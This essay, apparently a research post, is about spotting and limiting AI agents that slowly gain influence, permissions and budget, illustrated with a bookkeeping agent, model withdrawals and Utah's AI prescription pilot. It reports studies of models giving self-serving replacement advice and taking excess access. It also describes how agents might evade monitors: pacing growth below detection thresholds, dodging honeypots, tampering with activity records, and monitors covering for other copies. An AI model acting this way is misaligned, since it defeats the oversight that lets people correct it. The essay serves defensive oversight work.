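An alarm shows that growth has changed but not why. Skumanich and Kim want people to review the questions such signals raise, and their framework does not infer intent. If version 2 of the bookkeeping model grew faster, the obvious explanation would be that customers like it. Four observations would make influence-seeking a more likely explanation, though each could also have an innocent cause. In each case, a vendor could run a randomised comparison to help decide.

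| Observation | Innocent explanation | Randomised comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for access beyond its task | Its narrower tools keep failing | Give half the agents narrow tools that always work |
| Its advice favours keeping it | Switching really is costly | Tell half the agents that the product under review is a rival's |
| It keeps permissions it does not use | Nobody has cleaned them up | Remove unused permissions at random and see which ones agents request again |
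| Its authority grows in similar ways at unrelated companies | They all received the same update | Give the update to a random half of the companies first |

A monitoring system can recognise a request for access beyond the task only if somebody has written down what the task is. Chetan Arora of Monash University made this point to The Indian Express, arguing that such a system is only as good as the boundary it checks against.

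Even clear overreach may be innocent. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six tools was enough for the task, but the narrow ones sometimes returned temporary errors. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after errors. It chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. This looks more like a workaround for failing tools than a plan to gain power. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, cites research showing similar behavior in people, who routinely grant excessive permissions on their phones out of habit.

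A vendor could get stronger evidence by offering the agent access that would not help with its task. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking, applies this idea by making power-seeking independent of the assigned task and checking that the model was not driven to it by being unable to do the task. If the bookkeeping agent asked for the personnel database as often when the database was useless as when it was useful, broken tools would be a poor explanation for the requests.

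The evidence on self-serving advice is more worrying. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better. Each model considered the same scores twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 models reversed their advice in their own favour more than 40% of the time. The rate was 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models often invented switching costs when they were the system in use, then dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement.

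These models may have been arguing for whichever side the prompt gave them, as a lawyer would. More reasoning also reduced the reversals: a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering reversed its advice 33.2% of the time, compared with 76.6% for a version that does not. But a company that asks its agent whether to renew its contract puts the agent in the same position as the system in use, so the advice could entrench the agent whatever caused the reversals.

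A bias towards AI in general could look like self-promotion too. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models repeatedly put AI first when recommending things such as investments and fields of study. An agent with this bias might prefer any AI product, including a rival's, to a human clerk. Changing the identity the agent is given would help separate the two biases. In 20 of 24 tests in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models gave higher ratings to the job candidate or software that matched their identity, and telling a model that it was a different model changed the effect.

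The bookkeeping vendor could therefore have 300 copies of the agent review the same contract, with hiring a clerk as one option. It would tell 100 copies that the product is their own, 100 that it is a rival's, and 100 nothing about who made it. If 70% of the first group and 40% of each of the others recommend renewal, telling copies that the product is their own raises the renewal rate by 30 points, a gap that chance would very rarely produce. If all three groups reject the clerk equally often, the cause is more likely a general preference for AI, or the clerk may be the worse choice.

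Unused permissions are weak evidence of unwanted accumulation because they are so common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed. By comparison, an agent with four unused permissions out of eleven has little excess access. The vendor can learn more by removing some unused permissions and seeing which ones agents request again. If agents need neither the power to approve suppliers nor access to the calendar, but ask again only for the power to approve suppliers, the vendor should investigate.

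Similar growth at unrelated companies could mean that copies of a model share a goal or that they share a weakness. *FORTIS* (2026) reports that agents take more access than they need under ordinary conditions, and that this pattern is consistent across model families. If models from rival developers show the same pattern, a common goal is an unlikely explanation.

For version 2, the vendor could update a random 2,500 of the 5,000 companies and wait three months before updating the others. If a company's growth over three months typically varies by 20 points, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. An extra 2 points of growth in the updated group would stand out clearly, and the vendor would know the update caused it.

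The vendor would still not know whether customers were rewarding better work. To find out, it could recheck entries from both groups and prevent a random half of the updated agents from proposing changes to their own role. If limits grow just as fast without the proposals, the agents are not gaining authority through them. If growth slows, the proposals were helping to raise the limits, and the vendor can look at whether accepting them saved the companies money.

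Finding several signs is stronger evidence than finding one, but not by as much as it seems. Suppose one product in 100 seeks influence, and each sign appears in 80% of those products and 30% of ordinary ones. One sign raises the probability from 1% to about 2.6%. All four would raise it to 34% if they were independent. But a single innocent cause, such as unreliable tools, could make an agent request broad access, keep it in case of another failure, and do the same at every company. The probability would then be lower than 34%, which is why the experiments are worth running.

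### Agents that adapt to the monitor

An influence-seeking agent might also avoid showing any of these signs. Christiano argues in *What failure looks like* that suppressing influence-seeking requires an "epistemic advantage", which means understanding the situation better than the system does. An agent that understood the cumulative-sum test could deliberately speed up its growth by only half a point a month to avoid detection. If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to check, people will have to automate the monitoring, and the monitors could become influence-seeking for the same reasons as the agents.

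Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a "deployment influence seeker", a system that wants people to choose to use it, by whatever means, and that would be especially hard to catch. Developers might catch a system that wants only high reward by honestly offering it control of its own training in a sealed environment, because it would have reason to take the reward even if this exposed it. The influence seeker would decline, because getting caught would end its deployment. Developers who keep retraining models until they stop seeing misbehaviour may therefore end up with the kind that hides best. An influence seeker used as a monitor might also keep quiet about another copy's misconduct, since a report could get both withdrawn.

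A metric can fail in this way even if no AI system is trying to evade it. If customers became wary of agents with fast-growing payment limits, a vendor could leave the limits alone and make it easier to add suppliers, which would also raise the total. The first part of Christiano's essay gives a similar example, in which law enforcement reduces complaints by suppressing them instead of preventing crime. The identity test has the same weakness, because a model trained on it may learn to give consistent advice in tests while still favouring itself in ordinary work.

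A monitor does not have to be cleverer than the agent in every respect. A shop owner can count the money in the till without being cleverer than a thief. If a bank stores its bookkeeping agent's payment limit, a monitor can check that limit even if the agent hides its motives. The agent must not be able to alter these records, because agents have already tried to tamper with records of their own activity, according to The Indian Express. This approach works better for money and access than for trust and dependence, because a manager whom an agent has persuaded not to check its work may sincerely report that all is well.

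Random checks also make it harder for an agent to escape detection by disguising only some of its permissions. If an agent has obtained 50 unjustified permissions across its customers, an auditor who examines a random 5% of all permissions has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of them. The agent cannot know which ones to disguise, though the auditor still has to recognise that a permission is unjustified.

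Developers can also keep some measures out of training, so that models have no chance to learn to satisfy them. Redwood Research recommends this kind of care but warns that it may not be enough, because other changes to training can make a model better at avoiding detection in general. Competition may also tempt a developer that keeps finding misalignment to train against the last measure it had kept out of training instead of delaying a release.

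None of these methods would expose an influence-seeking agent that did excellent work, asked for nothing and accepted whatever people offered. But the records would still show its budget and permissions, and a company can limit those without determining whether the agent is seeking influence.

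## Acting on a slow warning

A record of an agent's growing budget and permissions helps only if acting on it is still practical for the company. At month 12, the bookkeeping company would have needed four months to return the work to people, so a manager who got the first warning then might have agreed with it and still kept the agent.

### The timing condition

Let D be the time from the start of unwanted growth until somebody detects it, C the time to decide what to do, R the time to replace the agent, and L the time until dependence makes removal unacceptable. The company can act in time if

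D + C + R < L.

Waiting also makes R larger, because staff leave and skills fade. Suppose the unwanted growth starts at month 0, and the company considers removal unacceptable from month 12, when nobody on the staff can take over. A cumulative-sum test raises an alarm in month 8, as in the earlier example. Returning the work to people would take three weeks at month 6 and four months at month 12, so if this time rises steadily in between, it is about 1.8 months at month 8. A manager who decides at once finishes shortly before month 10, but one who takes two months to decide finishes about three months later, just before month 13, which is too late.

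A slower change that takes 27 months to detect would leave no chance at all, unless dependence also grew more slowly.

The company can shorten C by deciding in advance what it will do. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in which AI developers choose triggers beforehand and prepare graded responses, from blocking certain users or features to shutting a model down. The plan is meant for sudden incidents, but a doubled budget could also be a trigger. Developers can do little of this once people have downloaded a model's weights, so the company running the agent would need its own plan.

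The same condition applies to whole societies, although L is much harder to estimate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegation alone does not make a loss of control permanent, because people may keep real decision rights, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Nobody knows how to predict when these safeguards would stop working, but past cases of people withdrawing AI systems from use give some evidence about C and R.

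### Two sudden withdrawals

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It restored access to both models on 1 July, though at first only some US organisations got Mythos 5 back. With better records of who was using the models, Anthropic could have made a narrower withdrawal. Such records could also help a developer narrow a withdrawal meant to reduce accumulated influence.

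Two days after the order, more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Other customers switched to alternatives. *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, advice from the software company Cosmic to its customers, explains that work rerouted to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 would stay there until the customer switched it back.

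*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) measures the effect on OpenRouter, a service that lets software send requests to many developers' models. Anthropic's share of the text that customers sent to models fell from 20.7% in the week of the release to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The post attributes the drop to the ban, but the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 during the suspension at a tenth of Fable 5's price, so some customers may have left to save money.

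The week before the release is also a fairer baseline. Anthropic then handled about 4.6 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models process), which was 19.1% of a smaller total. In late June it handled about 5.6 trillion, so customers apparently kept using its other models.

OpenRouter's customers are probably less dependent than most, because the service makes it easy to switch. The research company Forrester also judged, in *Total Recall*, that most companies had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. Gartner agrees in *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* that the immediate impact was limited, but warns that some processes might "fail back" to people if they needed the best available model. The episode shows that a model can disappear for every customer in one evening, but it is weak evidence about removing an agent that has done a job for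 a year.

People had used GPT-4o for much longer when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had grown attached to the older model, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days. A newer model was available immediately, so R was close to zero, yet users still got the decision reversed.

The protests showed that removing a model can be unpopular even when a substitute is ready. But people also complain about losing things they merely like, so it is unclear from the protests how many users had difficulty functioning without GPT-4o. Because OpenAI reversed the removal so quickly, nobody learned whether the attachment would have faded after a month.

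### Seven months at the Pentagon

The best evidence on how difficult it is to remove an AI system comes from the US Department of Defense, which had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth was not responding to signs that Claude had gained too much influence, so the case is evidence only of how long it takes to decide to remove a system and then replace it.

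Predictions of how long replacement would take varied widely. Sources in *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* expected that getting an equally powerful tool onto classified networks would take three months or longer. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). The department did not announce that it had stopped using Claude until after a court ruling on 25 September, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. That was at least seven months after the order.

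Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that changing the model itself takes minutes, and one of its sources called the change simple. But Palantir, a contractor, had used Claude to build parts of Maven, the military's intelligence and targeting platform, and would have to rebuild them. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data, and some staff went back to doing such searches in Excel.

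Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that people would keep looking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Replacing an agent can therefore be risky even when the new one is just as good. A company could reduce this risk by checking the new agent's work as closely as it once checked the old one's.

People also delayed the withdrawal. Some staff replaced Claude slowly because they were still using it to automate their work, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to wait, hoping for a settlement. A Pentagon memo allowed exemptions for critical work with "no viable alternative", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. The memo also prioritized removing Claude from the most sensitive systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Anthropic challenged the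 government in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. C is longer than the time a leader takes to give an order, because the people who depend on a system can keep reopening the decision.

Accounts of the last months conflict. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, the week before it announced that it had stopped (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the move look easy. Some of the contractors who described it as hard thought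 Claude was the best tool.

Even a complete account would describe a switch from one AI developer to others, because the department turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI and never tried to return all of the work to people. Kahn described Claude's role as closer to a chatbot's than an agent's. An agent with its own budget and permissions might be harder to replace. But approvals for classified networks are unusually slow, so an ordinary company might need less than seven months.

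### Authority that widens by rule

A company might avoid a rushed withdrawal by deciding in advance how an agent's authority will grow. Utah is trying this in a pilot program where an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the system's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards.

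The bookkeeping agent's authority grew through decisions that few people besides the manager knew about. Under Utah's rule, anyone can find out what the AI system may do now, what it may do next and what has to happen before then. Opponents can therefore object before a step takes effect. Associations of physicians and pharmacists objected when Utah announced the pilot, according to Stanford HAI's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*.

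The drawback is that physicians gather less evidence as their trust grows. If they find no serious errors in the first 250 patients, they can say with 95% confidence that the serious error rate is below about 1.2%. If they find none in all 1,250, the bound falls to about 0.24%. After that, they learn only from the cases they still check.

Suppose the system later renews 1,000 prescriptions a week, physicians check a random 20 of them, and a model update raises the rate of serious errors from 0.2% to 2%. A full review would find about 20 errors in the first week, up from the usual 2, and somebody would probably notice. The sample would contain no errors in two weeks out of three. After ten weeks, physicians would have found about four errors, on average, which is enough to be suspicious because they would usually have found none over the same period before the update. By then the system would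 have made about 200 serious errors.

Utah could reduce this risk by returning to full review for 250 patients after every model update. That would take little of the physicians' time, and it would stop Utah from trusting a new model based on an old model's record.

Such a rule also has to state what it counts. Stanford FSI describes the pilot as counting patients, but IT Brief UK describes a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the system renews that class on its own. If there were ten classes, this would require 2,500 reviews before the system was fully independent.

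The rule should also define a passing result. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Their disagreement with the other 9% may reflect caution more than danger, but if nobody sets a standard beforehand, the company will have a strong incentive to argue that its result is good enough.

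### Four limits that work without an alarm

Utah grants companies in its program permission for only one to three years. An expiry date like this forces somebody to make a decision even if no monitor has raised an alarm. Caps on spending, outage drills and limits on concentration could do the same.

| Limit | Who could impose it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring permissions | The company, its software vendor or a licensing authority | Time spent on renewals, and interrupted work when a needed permission lapses |
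| Cap on unsupervised spending | The company, its bank or its insurer | Staff time to approve payments above the cap |
| Outage drills | The company, or a regulator of essential services | Lost work during the drill and catching up afterwards |
| Concentration limit | A regulator, a government or a large buyer | Building and securing a second system, which may be worse |

Expiring permissions take little time to renew. If the bookkeeping agent's eleven permissions expire every three months and each renewal takes ten minutes, the company spends about seven hours a year on them. But people may renew everything without looking, much as users of coding agents approve nearly every action. The software could help by letting unused permissions lapse unless somebody gives a reason to keep them. Expiry also doesn't preserve skills, so if nobody else can pay the bills, the manager will have to renew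 the agent's permission to pay them.

A spending cap can preserve some skill as well as limit losses. Suppose the agent pays 90 bills a month, averaging $1,000 each, and the company caps its unsupervised payments at $60,000. Somebody has to approve the other 30, which takes five hours a month at ten minutes each. That person stays in practice, so L becomes longer. The bank is well placed to enforce the cap because the agent cannot change the bank's settings. But if all 5,000 companies adopt the same cap, their agents can together pay out $300 million a month unsupervised, so somebody still has to watch the total.

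An outage drill measures R directly. Turning the agent off for one day each quarter affects less than 2% of its working days. But most invoices can wait a day, so a company could pass this drill and still be unable to manage without the agent for a month. A week-long drill that includes the monthly closing of the accounts would be more informative but also more disruptive.

Forrester recommends that companies test substitute models before they need them and list every process that depends on one particular model. These steps prepare a company to change developers, but it should also practise working without any AI, because returning work to people can take much longer than switching agents, as in the bookkeeping example.

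Financial regulation has a partial precedent for concentration limits. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to assess whether they rely too much on one technology supplier and to plan how to leave a supplier that supports a critical function. European authorities also oversee the technology suppliers they designate as critical to the financial sector. The law does not cap a supplier's market share.

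A strict cap would reduce the largest loss that one fault could cause. In the earlier example, a fault shared by all 10,000 agents could cost $20 million. If no model may run more than a quarter of the agents, the same fault could cost at most $5 million. With four equally reliable models, such faults would happen about four times as often, so the average loss would not change. But companies may survive four $5 million losses much more easily than one $20 million loss.

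Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a separate supplier. A customer that moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in June had a different model but still depended on Anthropic, and Hegseth's order covered both models. Using two American developers gives a customer some protection against a faulty model, but less against an order from the US government. Forrester warns that moving to a European or Chinese developer would only replace one government's control with another's. Michael had good reason to blame Anthropic, but he called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of who developed it.

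### Are the limits worth it?

If these limits worked well, people might not need to detect slow changes. A manager who knows that the agent cannot spend more than the company can afford to lose, and that staff could take over within a week, does not need to know whether limits are growing by 3% or 5% a month. Checking a budget against a cap takes one reading, while a cumulative-sum test can take years to detect a small change in growth.

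This argument is mostly right about money and access within one company. It works less well for trust, because no setting controls how carefully a reviewer reads. People can also raise a limit whenever it becomes inconvenient. The Pentagon's exemptions were for work with no viable alternative, which is where dependence was greatest. A company that uses limits should therefore record each request to raise them, including the ones it refuses.

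The stronger objection is that limits sacrifice real benefits. The executives who protested in June argued that the government had taken the best models away from people defending computer systems. Utah started its Doctronic pilot partly because some patients cannot easily see or afford a clinician. If AI systems turn out to make fewer prescribing errors than physicians do, widening their authority slowly will harm some patients. Extra human review may also not catch many mistakes, as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests.

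Competition will probably make voluntary limits weakest in industries with thin profits, where few companies can afford drills and a second system. Banks, insurers and regulators could apply the same limit to every competitor, but a badly chosen limit would then harm the whole industry.

Drills and expiry dates seem the best place to start, because a good agent keeps nearly all of its work. The bookkeeping company could run a drill every six months and agree to train another clerk before raising any limit if returning the work to people would take more than two weeks. The drill at month 6 would have shown that it would take three weeks, so the company would have acted two months before the statistical alarm, while one employee could still do the job and teach it.
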